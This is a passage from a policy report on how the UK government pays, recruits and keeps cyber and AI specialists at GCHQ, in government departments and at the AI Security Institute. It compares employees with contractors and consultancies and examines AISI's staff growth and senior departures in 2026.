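GCHQ also offers substantial training. In its advert for senior engineers, it promises up to 30% of working time for personal development, mentors and money for formal qualifications. AISI offers five days a year for development. GCHQ took 212 students on short placements in 2023–24, and its associate engineers attend courses while they work. Recruiting people this early is a sensible way to find them before industry does, but the training also makes them more employable elsewhere. An associate who becomes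 a software engineer at GCHQ gets a rise of about £6,200, which a company that wants a trained engineer with security clearance can easily beat.

Cheltenham has fewer technology employers than London, so someone with a house and children at school there has less temptation to move. But GCHQ is no longer the only choice in the town for this kind of work. In autumn 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised a permanent job there at £57,000 to £62,000, on a team that works closely with the institute's national security partners. The bottom of that range is £6,646 above GCHQ's minimum for a senior engineer. The armed forces are also recruiting. In *Cyber Operator*, the Royal Air Force promises more than £40,000 to start, extra pay for skills and much shorter military training.

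GCHQ warns applicants that recruitment, including vetting, may take six to nine months, and advises them to keep their current jobs until they have a final offer. The people AISI wants usually start a new job about a week after applying. GCHQ accepts only British citizens, who may hold a second nationality. Applicants must stop taking recreational drugs when they apply, and may discuss the application only with a partner or close relative.

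Slow vetting also makes retention more important. If an engineer resigns with a month or two of notice, the team could be short-staffed for more than half a year, even if GCHQ advertises the job the same day. GCHQ could therefore reasonably pay more to keep a vetted engineer than to attract a new one. Its adverts suggest that it does this to some extent, because the largest skills payments come after people join.

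GCHQ's limits on home working are probably a growing disadvantage. It allows some, but less than many employers because so much of the work is secret, and engineers must live within commuting distance of the office. A pay scheme can compensate people for these limits but can't remove them.

### What secrecy hides

GCHQ does not publish how many cyber specialists it employs, how many leave each year, or how much it spends on retention and skills payments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the payments work. The committee's report gives no separate staff total for the NCSC and shows the share of GCHQ's effort that goes on cyber security only as asterisks.

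The committee removes such details at the agencies' request, after making them explain how publication would do harm. It says publishing each agency's budget would help hostile states work out the scale and focus of its work. That is a good reason to hide how many people work on Russia, but a weaker one to hide GCHQ's contractor bill, which the committee published in 2011 and now redacts.

The agencies' combined pay bill rose by 12% in 2023–24, from £1.33 billion to £1.49 billion, while their average staff numbers rose by about 3%. The pay bill per person therefore rose by about 9%, but the published totals don't show whether the increase went to all staff or mostly to specialists.

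The figures are also old. The committee's latest staff numbers, published in December 2025, are for March 2024. It published no annual report in 2024 because of the general election, and says a shortage of resources has at times left it unable to do its job.

### Cyber jobs across government

Departments compete with GCHQ for many of the same people, and their shortages are better documented. In January 2025 the National Audit Office reported that one in three government cyber security jobs had been vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24, and it called skills gaps the biggest risk to the government's defences (*Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*). Its full report, *Government cyber resilience* (2025), adds that more than half the cyber jobs in several departments were vacant.

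The auditors drew on independent assessments of 58 critical IT systems, which revealed significant weaknesses. They also interviewed officials from the NCSC, other parts of government and the British Library, which was still recovering from a serious attack in 2023. Computer Weekly reported their finding that 70% of specialist security architects were on temporary contracts. Security architects design secure systems, so departments were relying on temporary staff for some of their most sensitive work.

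The one-in-three figure includes both empty jobs, where nobody does the work, and jobs filled by contractors, who cost more. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), an MP asked officials how many of the 751 vacancies in the auditors' report were really empty, and they could not say. If those 751 are the one in three, the government had about 2,250 cyber jobs. Trendall's figures for 2023 add up to only 546, so the two counts probably cover different organisations.

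The Cabinet Office did much better at staffing its own cyber team. When it set up the team, 32% of the planned jobs were vacant. This fell to 12% by May 2024, and by March 2025 the team was full. Cat Little, the civil service's chief operating officer, told the MPs that small policy departments have the most trouble attracting top specialists, who prefer places like the Ministry of Defence.

Little also admitted that, a couple of years earlier, hiring some technology specialists had taken up to nine months on average. In a recent trial, her department did it in two weeks. If other departments can do the same, faster hiring may help them as much as a pay rise would, at least for jobs that do not need the highest clearance.

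In their own report in May 2025, the MPs criticised low pay and slow recruitment, and asked the Cabinet Office to estimate how many cyber vacancies it needed to fill after that year's Spending Review, according to UKAuthority's *MPs highlight gaps in Whitehall’s cyber resilience*. The government replied in September 2025 but does not seem to have published a newer vacancy rate. In later evidence to Parliament, the government's deputy chief information security officer still described cyber resilience across the public sector as extremely low. The government has since added cyber jobs to the digital and data pay framework, but it is too early to see the effect.

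### Paying more than the prime minister

At the same hearing, an MP suggested that the government would have to accept headlines about an expert earning more than the prime minister, who was then paid about £172,000. Little replied that this would have to happen if the government wanted to attract such people.

Little was probably thinking of a small number of senior people. She went straight on to talk about recruiting the government's most senior chief information officers and the need for leadership as well as technical skill, and she did not promise such salaries to engineers. The press took her remark to mean cyber specialists generally. The summary of The Register's story on Vumetric refers to "future cyber hires".

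Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, added that high salaries would still be significantly cheaper than contractors. This is plausible for senior security consultants, who charge much more than average. But an employee on £172,000 would cost about £222,000 with the usual pension contribution, while the average digital contractor costs £182,000, so his argument would not justify such a salary for an ordinary specialist.

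So far the government has offered such salaries mainly to managers, including DSIT's digital directors general. Even with the largest skills payment, GCHQ's lead software engineers earn less than half the prime minister's salary.

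## Buying skills from contractors and consultancies

In 2009–10 a contractor cost GCHQ about three times as much as an employee, and in 2023 the ratio was almost the same for digital staff across the public sector. Departments still buy in specialists, largely because limits on pay and staff numbers make it hard to employ them. For similar work, a contractor probably costs about twice as much as an employee. Hiring a contractor can still be cheaper if the job takes less than half a year.

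### What departments buy

The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025), a report on the use of consultants, lists the Cabinet Office's categories of outside help. "Contingent labour" means contractors, agency workers and temps who work within a department's structure, usually for a day rate. Under a managed service, a supplier runs a service such as IT support for the department. Consultants advise on a particular project and are paid for an agreed output. "Professional services" means routine expert work, such as legal advice or training.

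One firm may provide several of these under the same contract. The Home Office described a £51 million mobile communications programme as its largest consultancy contract, although the contract included services not normally classed as consultancy.

The category has mattered because each had its own controls, most of which ended in April 2026.

| Type of help | Main control until March 2026 | Since April 2026 |
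|---|---|---|
| Individual contractor | Cabinet Office approval at £1,000 a day or more | The department decides |
| Digital team or specialist on a "digital outcomes" contract | Central digital spending control | The department decides |
| Consultancy | Sign-off by the permanent secretary or a minister, plus Cabinet Office approval above £20 million | Cabinet Office approval no longer needed |

The Treasury must still approve spending above each department's general limit. The Cabinet Office's *Contingent labour spend control* confirms that the day-rate control has ended, and the UK government's *Digital assurance playbook* (2026) does the same for digital spending. A department can now pay a contractor any day rate without asking the Cabinet Office, but a salary above £174,000 still usually needs the Chief Secretary's approval.

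The Cabinet Office approved all 246 requests it received under the day-rate control in 2024, according to the Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* (2025). The Office for Value for Money took this as evidence that departments could make these decisions themselves. The control may have deterred some weak requests, but it also gave suppliers a reason to charge £999 a day.

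### Why managers buy instead of hiring

Contractors and consultants do not count towards the annual limit on pay rises or the limits on staff numbers. A manager who has money for five developers but permission to employ only three can hire two contractors, even though they will cost more than employees.

The way the Treasury divides budgets can also make it easier for departments to buy digital projects than to employ teams. Departments get separate budgets for day-to-day spending, which normally covers salaries, and for capital investment. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's review of digital government found that managers could get capital funding more easily and could often charge suppliers' fees to it. Less than half of the new digital spending that officials reviewed in 2020 and 2021 was for day-to-day costs, compared with a public sector benchmark of 78%.

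In 2021 the government set up a cheaper alternative to consultancies. The Government Consulting Hub was an in-house consultancy with 70 to 100 staff, and it charged departments only enough to cover its running costs. The Cabinet Office closed it in January 2023 to reduce the size of the civil service. Germany's state-owned equivalent has more than 900 staff.

After the 2024 election, the government replaced the cap on civil service numbers with savings targets for administration budgets, according to the Institute for Government. This should weaken the incentive to use contractors, because expensive contractors make a savings target harder to meet. But departments told the National Audit Office in 2025 that pay limits and occasional hiring freezes still made it hard to recruit and keep skilled staff.

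### What a contractor costs

Both contractors and employees work about 220 days a year after holidays and other absences. The average digital contractor cost £182,000 in 2023, or £827 a day. The table compares the cost of contractors at £827 and £1,000 a day with the cost of employing a GDS senior developer in London, halfway up the skill-based range, and an AISI researcher at Level 7.

| | GDS senior developer | AISI Level 7 | Contractor at £827 a day | Contractor at £1,000 a day |
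|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary or fees | £78,137 | £145,000 | £182,000 | £220,000 |
| Employer pension contribution | £17,851 | £21,613 | – | – |
| Employer national insurance | £10,971 | £21,000 | – | – |
| Apprenticeship levy | £391 | £725 | – | – |
| Total | £107,350 | £188,338 | £182,000 | £220,000 |

Employers pay national insurance of 15% on salary above £5,000. Large employers also pay a 0.5% apprenticeship levy, according to GLAA's *Charge Rate Guidance* (2026), a guide for labour suppliers. The table excludes recruitment, equipment and office costs.

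The contractor on £1,000 a day costs twice as much as the GDS developer, and the average contractor costs 1.7 times as much. The government's review put the ratio at three to one, but its average for permanent staff was £61,000, which is less than a senior developer's base salary in London. That average must include many junior staff, while departments probably use contractors mostly for experienced work. A ratio of about two is therefore a better guide for a manager choosing between a contractor and a permanent employee for the same job. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government's use of external consultants* supports this ratio, repeating a 2016 finding that specialist temporary staff often cost twice as much as permanent ones.

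AISI pays its most senior researchers so much that they cost about as much as contractors. A Level 7 researcher costs slightly more than the average digital contractor and only £31,662 less than one on £1,000 a day. However, a contractor with the same AI expertise would very probably charge more than £1,000 a day. AISI could use quotes from such contractors as evidence that its technical allowance saves money.

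*Pay purpose parity talent gap still holding government back*, an opinion article, suggests that a consultant might receive £600 of a £1,000 day rate. The consultancy uses the rest to cover pensions, compliance, business risk and the time consultants spend between projects. At £600 a day, a consultant would earn £132,000 over 220 days, so a specialist could earn much more by leaving a GDS job for a consultancy.

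### When a contractor is cheaper

At £1,000 a day, 107 days of a contractor's time cost as much as employing the GDS developer for a year. The contractor is cheaper if the department needs fewer days than that and would have no useful work for an employee afterwards. For example, a two-week check of a system's security would cost £10,000 and wouldn't justify a permanent post.

An employee on a six-month contract would cost about half as much as a contractor for the same period, but recruiting one takes time. If it takes four months, an urgent job may be over before the employee arrives, and delaying a large programme can easily cost more than a few months of contractor fees.

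Suppliers make a similar argument. Tamzen Isacsson, who runs the Management Consultancies Association, called it "unrealistic" to expect the government to employ a large pool of private sector experts, and said it was much cheaper to use them for short projects (City AM's *Reeves vows to halve consultancy bill, but government can't track its spending*). She is right about short projects, but her argument does not cover a contractor who stays for two years or a consultancy that a department hires repeatedly for the same task.

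### The 2017 change to off-payroll tax

Many contractors work through their own limited companies, which has often let them pay less tax than an employee on the same income. Until April 2017 the contractor's company decided whether the tax rules, often called IR35, treated a job as employment. Since then a public body that uses a contractor has had to decide this. If the person works much as an employee would, whoever pays the contractor's company must deduct income tax and national insurance.

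The change makes some contractors more expensive. If a department directly pays a contractor's company £220,000 a year for a job that counts as employment, it also owes about £32,000 in employer national insurance. The contractor would then cost 2.3 times as much as the GDS developer. Contractors who lose a tax advantage also have a reason to ask for a higher rate.

A department that makes the wrong decision about a worker's status can owe the unpaid tax. The compliance firm CoComply warns in *UK government overhauls public procurement* that this risk increases when a department moves work from one category to another, because the people and their daily tasks often stay the same. A supplier that delivers a finished service becomes responsible for checking its own workers' status. Calling a group of contractors a "managed service" does not transfer that responsibility if the department still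 directs their work every day.

### How much the government spends

The public sector spent about £26 billion on digital technology and staff in 2023, of which £14.5 billion went to contractors, managed services and IT consultants.

| Spending in 2023 | Share of the total | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Managed services | 25% | £6.5 billion |
| IT consultants | 19% | £4.9 billion |
| Contractors | 12% | £3.1 billion |
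| Permanent staff | Just under 20% | £5 billion |

The remainder went mostly on equipment, software and the like. About three-quarters of the money spent on people and services went to outside suppliers. Outside workers probably did a smaller share of the work than that, because they cost more than in-house staff.

Trendall reported that in April 2025 Cat Little set out how a larger digital profession would help the government shed 7,000 contractors. Replacing them all with employees would save almost £850 million a year at the review's average saving of £121,000 each. That is eight times DSIT's estimate of £105.5 million for the digital pay framework. Either the framework would replace far fewer than 7,000 contractors, or officials expect to save much less on each one.

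Spending on consultancy is harder to measure. The National Audit Office compared four sources that the government uses for central departments:

| Source | 2017–18 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departments' annual reports | £0.94 billion | £1.34 billion | +43% |
| Departments' returns to the Treasury | £1.33 billion | £1.36 billion | +2% |
| Oxygen Finance, from published invoices | £1.49 billion | £1.68 billion | +13% |
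| Jaggaer, from internal purchasing records | £1.40 billion | £2.23 billion | +59% |

By one estimate, consultancy spending barely changed in five years, and by another it rose by more than half. The estimates differ mainly because departments and data firms define consultancy differently.

### The promise to halve consultancy spending

In July 2024 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised to stop all non-essential spending on consultants and to halve total consultancy spending in future years. She expected to save £550 million in 2024–25. The Cabinet Office put the saving at more than £1.2 billion by 2026 and announced new controls in November 2024, which required a permanent secretary to approve any consultancy contract worth more than £100,000 or lasting more than three months. Contracts above £600,000 or nine months needed a minister's approval.

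The 2024 controls replaced very little, because the previous government had abolished the Cabinet Office's strict central controls on consultancy in 2023 to reduce paperwork. Those central controls dated from 2010, when the Cabinet Office began to check any request of £20,000 or more. The 2024 controls operate inside each department, so they probably still apply even though most central approvals ended in April 2026.

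It is unclear whether spending has fallen. Tussell, a firm that analyses public spending data, counted a record £3.7 billion of government spending on consulting in 2024–25, according to *Government spending on consulting grows to record £3.7 billion* (2026). Its definition is clearly much broader than the Treasury's, so this figure does not prove that the government missed its target, but it also doesn't suggest that spending fell in the first year. City AM's *Government consultants pledge under threat as spending jumps* reported that, by Tussell's count, the Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the controls, spent over £221 million on consultants in Labour's first year, more than any other department.

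The Public Accounts Committee concluded in March 2026 that the government lacked good enough data to set meaningful targets. It also doubted that halving consultancy spending would reduce total spending on outside suppliers, since a department could meet the target by classifying the same help as professional services. The committee asked for three years of figures for all three categories of spending. Departments already published figures for two of the categories, and the Cabinet Office sent MPs those for the third, professional services, in July 2026.

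The government replied in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* that there was only "some anecdotal evidence" of departments breaking the rules. But it ordered an internal audit of 15 organisations with large consultancy bills, to check whether they were using the right definitions and had introduced the controls. The results were due in autumn 2026.

A stricter test will apply from April 2027. Departments must then consider whether buying a service is in the public interest before they plan a contract worth more than £1 million, according to Browne Jacobson's *Government publishes new insourcing guidance* (2026). Defence and security contracts are among the exemptions. The test is well timed because it comes before a department has chosen a supplier, but a team that still cannot employ the people it needs will find it easy to justify buying the service.

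### Weak buying and lost knowledge

Without its own experts, a department may not notice that a supplier's design is poor or its price too high. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) reports that government had about 6,000 commercial staff, but that its central buying agency had only 120 people with a digital focus. One commercial leader told the government's review that 250 more digital specialists were needed.

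Spending on managed digital services in 2023 exceeded the value of the contracts by more than 50%, partly because departments changed what they wanted. Twelve departments bought Google products through seven different resellers and missed volume discounts of 10%. Only 28% of the leaders surveyed thought their organisation could monitor its suppliers properly. In June 2026 the Public Accounts Committee complained in its *Letter to the Permanent Secretary at the Cabinet Office* (2026) that officials had marked several of its recommendations on digital suppliers as closed without fully carrying them out.

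Contractors also take what they have learned with them when they leave. The National Audit Office recommends contracts that require consultants to pass on their skills, and having civil servants work alongside them throughout, since handing over documents on the last day is not enough. The Health and Safety Executive did this successfully when it set up a new building safety regulator. But the civil servants need enough technical knowledge to learn from the consultants, and a department that has failed to recruit such people will keep hiring the same firm.

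In the National Audit Office's survey, 86% of the 48 officials who answered the question called consultants' contribution valuable. These officials worked in commercial teams or hired consultants themselves, so they were unlikely to be neutral. Departments and consultants agreed that consultants add least value when they only fill in during busy periods.

Jon Bance of the consultancy Leading Resolutions argued that the real problem was poor data, and that the government could not manage what it did not measure (Think Digital Partners' *Blanket consultancy cuts risk false economy warns expert* (2025)). He has an obvious interest in avoiding cuts, but the auditors' figures support his point about data. A department that cannot tell which specialists are useful may well cut the wrong contracts.

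Training people is a slower but more lasting solution. DVLA, the agency that licenses drivers and vehicles, has relied mainly on its own digital staff since 2015, and all its junior software engineers now come through its training programmes. Relying on training would be much harder for a unit like AISI, which needs experienced researchers immediately.

### Buying AI work

Departments without AI specialists already depend on suppliers. The environment department, Defra, has no permanent AI team, so it pays outsiders to develop AI tools and then struggles to put them into everyday use. The Department for Work and Pensions has its own AI directorate but still relied heavily on suppliers for tools that identify vulnerable people from their letters and help staff find information. Only 8% of AI projects across government could show measurable benefits and only 16% had forecast their costs, so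 it is hard to tell whether the suppliers were worth the money.

Suppliers are also using AI in their own work. The Public Accounts Committee said AI had transformed consultancy since 2022, when the government last updated its guide to buying consultancy services, and asked for new guidance. The government agreed to cover AI in a new edition, due in July 2026. The most useful change would be to pay for results instead of time. A department that pays by the day should not be billed for five days when a consultant uses AI to finish the analysis in one.

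Outsiders can learn little about such work from the Cabinet Office's own contracts. In July 2026 it hired Guidehouse, which calls itself an "AI-led" firm, to support its civil service reform programme. The contract was worth £1.7 million for less than four months, or more than £100,000 a week, but described the work only as "services furnished by specialist organisations" (Markson, 2026, *Cabinet Office signs up 'AI-led' professional services firm*).

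### AISI's outside partners

AISI has used outside specialists from the start. In September 2023, when it was still the Frontier AI Taskforce and had few researchers, it announced partnerships with four organisations, including ARC Evals (now METR), which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, and the security firm Trail of Bits. Using outside help was sensible because the taskforce needed results within weeks and very few people had done such tests. ARC Evals had also tested models for the companies that made them, so the government and the companies were relying on some of the same experts.

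AISI also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million and gives grants for work on keeping advanced AI systems under control. Grants let AISI support academics who would not leave their universities for a government job. But grant-funded research takes months or years, so AISI still needs its own staff to test new models at short notice.

Anyone looking for AISI's contracts should search under its parent department's name. Since February 2025, public bodies have had to publish much more about their contracts on a central website. Individual contractors will be harder to find, because a department may hire them through an agency under a contract that covers many teams.

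## Judging results: whom the AI Security Institute hired and who left

AISI had more than 100 technical staff by June 2026, three years after its parent department had only one AI researcher. This is impressive growth for an organisation that pays far less than the companies it competes with for staff. But several senior people left in 2026, and neither AISI nor the government seems to have published figures on staff turnover. AISI's pay was evidently high enough for many people who wanted to work there, but it is unclear how many would have come for less.

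### From one researcher to more than 100

Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, issued regular progress reports in its first year. The first, from the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), names the lone researcher as Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join the department that April. Hogarth measured the taskforce's growth by adding up its researchers' years of experience with the most advanced AI. The total passed 50 years within 11 weeks and, seven weeks later, reached 150, according to a second report by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023).

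A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* gives 14 researchers. It is undated but uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, which lasted only from September to November 2023. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 23 technical researchers in February, and AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported more than 30 in May. The 2026 figures come from AISI's advert for a director and the *About* page of its website.

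| Date | Technical staff | Combined experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | – | Over 50 years |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | – |
| October 2023 | – | 150 years |
| January–February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | – |
| June 2026 | Over 100 | – |
| November 2026 | Over 100 | – |

Total years of experience is a poor measure of a team's capacity, because one professor with 15 years counts as much as five people with three years each. Hiring a few senior academics can also raise the total quickly. In early 2024 the average was about seven years per researcher, so the team was fairly experienced for a young field. AISI left the measure out of its May 2024 report.

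In February 2024 Hogarth hoped to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. AISI's reviews of 2024 and 2025 contain no staff numbers, so it is unclear whether it met this target. If it grew steadily between May 2024 and June 2026, it would have had about 50 by December 2024, just enough. The later figures may also cover more kinds of job, because AISI counted "technical researchers" in 2024 and "technical staff" in 2026, and it has long treated software and interface engineers as technical.

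The total number of staff at the AI Security Institute is less certain. The institute has given figures of about 200 and about 250 in its adverts. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but was probably counting only technical staff.

These published totals show only net growth, which is consistent with very different rates of departure. AISI gained about 70 technical staff in the two years to June 2026. If 15% had left each year, the top of the range for digital staff elsewhere in government, AISI would have lost about 20 people and needed to hire about 90. At 30% a year, it would have lost about 40 and needed to hire about 110.

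### Where the recruits came from

The first researchers included people with experience at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several AI safety nonprofits. Others came from universities. Yarin Gal, the taskforce's first research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research before the Bletchley Park summit. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on how society should govern AI, joined on secondment.

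Hogarth's best-known recruit was Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In July 2023 a potential recruit had doubted that the taskforce would get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving agreed to join that December and started the following April. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, also became a research director. Pawan Mudigonda later joined in the same role from Google DeepMind, after working there on AlphaEvolve, a system for discovering algorithms.

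AISI does not publish how many of its staff have worked at leading AI companies. Its progress reports and website name six people who have served as research director or chief technology officer. Four of them had worked for or with OpenAI or Google DeepMind: Irving, Mudigonda, Jade Leung and Summerfield, who began collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. Leung worked on governance at OpenAI, such as regulation and safety procedures, not on building models. The proportion among ordinary researchers is probably lower, since AISI usually mentions it when it hires someone who was as senior as Irving at a company, and many of its junior staff must have come straight from university.

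Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks AI models' safeguards, was 25 in May 2026. After studying at Harvard, Davies chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. An AI company might have paid Davies much more, but would have been less likely to put someone so young in charge of a national testing team.

A New York Times article carried by The Star reported that many AISI staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty" in government, but it did not say how many. Recruiting even a dozen such people would be a remarkable achievement for a department. It would be poor evidence that the technical allowance attracts staff, though, because someone who gives up several million dollars is unlikely to have come for £145,000.

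Joining can also mean giving up investments. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, according to The Star. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right. The Treasury would not approve a salary high enough to compensate a recruit for a loss like that.

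### Whether the recruits could do the work

The institute's results are better evidence of its staff's ability than where they worked before. AISI evaluated 16 models in its first year, according to *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung), and the total had passed 30 by December 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). By then, AISI's researchers had also published a study in *Science* of how AI systems persuade people, which had over 76,000 participants.

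Speed matters as much as volume, because results are most useful while a company can still change its plans. In April 2026 AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of a new version of ChatGPT. A unit of generalists and consultants could hardly have done this.

AISI therefore seems to have hired capable people. This counters one possible criticism of the allowance, that the government was paying high salaries to people who could not get good jobs in industry, but it does not prove that AISI needed to pay them so much.

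### The departures of 2026

The table covers people who led AISI or held senior jobs there and whose next job is known. The lengths of service are approximate.

| Person | Came from | Main role at AISI | Time at AISI | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Planning the research | Six months, to early 2024 | Academic work and advocacy |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence | Research director | Three months, to early 2024 | Other projects in the field |
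| Oliver Ilott | Downing Street | Director | Two years, to autumn 2025 | Director general at DSIT |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Chief scientist | Two years, to mid-2026 | New research nonprofit |
| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ | Interim director | Almost a year, to August 2026 | GCHQ |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer | Three years, to September 2026 | Vice-chair of AISI and a Stanford fellowship |
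| Brigit Goebelbecker | – | Strategy principal | Two years, to autumn 2026 | Head of the Cooperative AI Foundation |

Irving announced the move in *Reflections on AISI* (May 2026), giving family reasons for returning to the San Francisco Bay Area. Irving called AISI "my favourite job to date", invited experienced researchers to apply for the vacancy, and planned to remain an adviser. Nothing in the post suggests that pay was a reason for leaving.

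Irving thought that government bureaucracy had become less of an obstacle at AISI because good results had earned the institute more freedom. By contrast, when staff were leaving GDS in 2015, Tom Loosemore blamed the civil service for failing to reinvent itself.

A higher salary would not have moved Irving's family to London, but an office in California might have helped. AISI announced in May 2024 that it would open one in San Francisco to recruit from both sides of the Atlantic. Its current *Careers* page lists offices only in Britain. If the San Francisco office never opened, or has closed, AISI lost a way to keep people who need to live in America.

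In June 2026 Irving and several colleagues launched a nonprofit called Sequent, which they later renamed Resolution. It works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. According to its launch announcement, Resolution combines researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how AI models learn. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the alignment team were among the founders, and more of the team's researchers joined them.

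The founders explained why they wanted a new organisation but did not give individual reasons for leaving their jobs. They thought AI companies were doing too narrow a range of safety research, and that theorists and engineers would make faster progress in one large team. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles. These are arguments against joining an AI company more than complaints about AISI.

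Losing several people from one team can do more damage than losing the same number across the institute. AISI's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, which had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams. The people who chose those grants would know best which were going well. AISI kept working on alignment, though, and in October it was advertising for someone to lead a group in its alignment section.

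Leung only partly left AISI. In September the Cabinet Office announced that she would give up two full-time roles, as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, because of "personal circumstances". She had already been dividing her time between AISI and Downing Street for a year. She became AISI's vice-chair and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The announcement does not give her hours at AISI, but she can presumably no longer run its technical work from day to day.

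### A change of leadership

The institute changed directors twice in about a year. Ilott, the founding director, moved to a more senior job in DSIT, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont had replaced him. Beaumont returned to GCHQ the following August, when Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had helped set up AISI, and Burnikell had worked there from the start.

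Both former directors stayed in government. Ilott's new job included oversight of AISI, and GCHQ could use what Beaumont had learned at the institute. A turnover figure that counted these moves as departures would understate how well AISI keeps people.

The technical leadership is a bigger concern. AISI planned for its director and a chief research officer to run the institute as equals. In November its website listed a director, a chief strategy officer and two research directors, but no chief research officer, chief scientist or chief technology officer. The website included Leung's new role, so it was reasonably up to date. AISI may therefore have had no overall technical head two months after she stepped down.

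The new director should provide some stability, because the government asked applicants to agree to stay for at least three years, although the contract does not require it. A similar understanding with research directors might be useful, but AISI would have to offer them contracts of at least three years.

### What the departures do and do not reveal

None of the people in the table went to work for an AI company. Goebelbecker also chose a nonprofit, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. But organisations publicise leaders' moves, and an engineer who leaves for Anthropic or Google may attract no attention. Gal has also stepped down as research director, but it is unclear when.

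There seem to be no published official figures on turnover or average length of service at AISI. The parliamentary answer about researchers gives only their number. The reviews by Beaumont and by Ilott and Leung describe a growing team but do not give the number of leavers. DSIT must know who has left its payroll, so it is more likely to have decided not to publish the figures than to lack the records.

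The length of service in the table is not a substitute. Several of these people stayed about two years, which is also the usual length of AISI's temporary contracts, but the sample is tiny and includes people on loan from other jobs. It also leaves out everyone who stayed, such as Summerfield, who joined in early 2024 and was still a research director in November 2026.

### Signs of strain

In its summer 2026 advert for a Pay and Reward Lead, the AI Security Institute listed pay and retention among its leaders' "top priorities". Another AISI official was already leading a project on pay.

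The advert describes AISI's problems with pay, retention and competitiveness as "complex and novel". Adverts often exaggerate a job's importance, but AISI would probably not have created this one if it found it easy to keep its researchers. The advert also appeared soon after Irving announced his departure, though AISI may have planned the post earlier, and it could have been trying to prevent a problem rather than respond to one.

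AISI wanted the recruit to build a "robust and trusted evidence base" for decisions on pay. This suggests that even AISI lacked good enough evidence on what its allowance achieved. Outsiders probably can't judge its effect more accurately.

In 2023 the taskforce argued that it could not match companies' pay but could compete on its mission. Resolution is a new kind of competitor because, as a nonprofit working on AI safety, it can offer much the same mission and also has a lot of money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant from a large charitable funder, of which $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. The full $160 million is about £120 million at $1.33 to the pound, nearly twice AISI's annual funding of £66 million, though the grant may have to last for several years.

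Resolution says it pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities but cannot match the shares that AI companies offer. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, some working remotely from London, so a researcher could leave AISI for Resolution without moving. Its founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by competing with other organisations for them.

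AISI still has some advantages over a nonprofit. It can influence ministers directly, and AI companies may be reluctant to show their best models to a small organisation with weaker security. Resolution does not plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, so AISI can continue to recruit promising people early in their careers. But more of them may leave for Resolution and similar organisations once trained.

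### Why the effect of pay is hard to separate

A fair test would compare AISI with a similar institute that offered the same work at ordinary civil service pay, but none exists. AISI has advertised the allowance since its launch, so there is also no earlier period without it to use as a comparison.

The mission attracted people. Irving, in *Why I joined AISI*, gave two reasons for leaving DeepMind: progress on AI safety was too slow, and too few senior technical people were helping governments to coordinate. Irving asked many people for advice, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice. The article does not mention pay, but people rarely discuss their salary in an article meant to attract recruits, so the omission doesn't prove that Irving would have accepted any salary.

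Timing also helped. The taskforce started recruiting in the summer of 2023, when AI was constantly in the news and the Prime Minister was about to host a world summit on its risks. Researchers had a rare chance to shape a new institution, and some in the San Francisco area were privately urging their friends to join. A department offering the same salaries for a routine project in a quieter year would probably have hired far fewer researchers.

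Good recruits then attracted others. In the February 2024 report, Hogarth encouraged researchers to apply by naming the experts they could work with. If the allowance persuaded one respected person to join, it might indirectly have brought in several more, but crediting it with those later recruits would overstate its effect if that person had joined for the mission.

Access to unreleased models also attracts specialists, but that access varies over time. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the original Mythos model for testing. In September it did not get early access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, which cited the Financial Times. If recruitment became harder that autumn, the cause could have been pay, access or the loss of Leung and Irving.

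AISI's frozen pay scale is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the effects of pay. Its technical staff more than tripled between May 2024 and June 2026, while the total salaries on the scale stayed the same and inflation reduced their value. Rising pay therefore cannot explain the growth. But AISI may not have grown without the salaries it already offered, and it might have grown faster, or kept more senior people, if it had raised them.

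### Which figures would help

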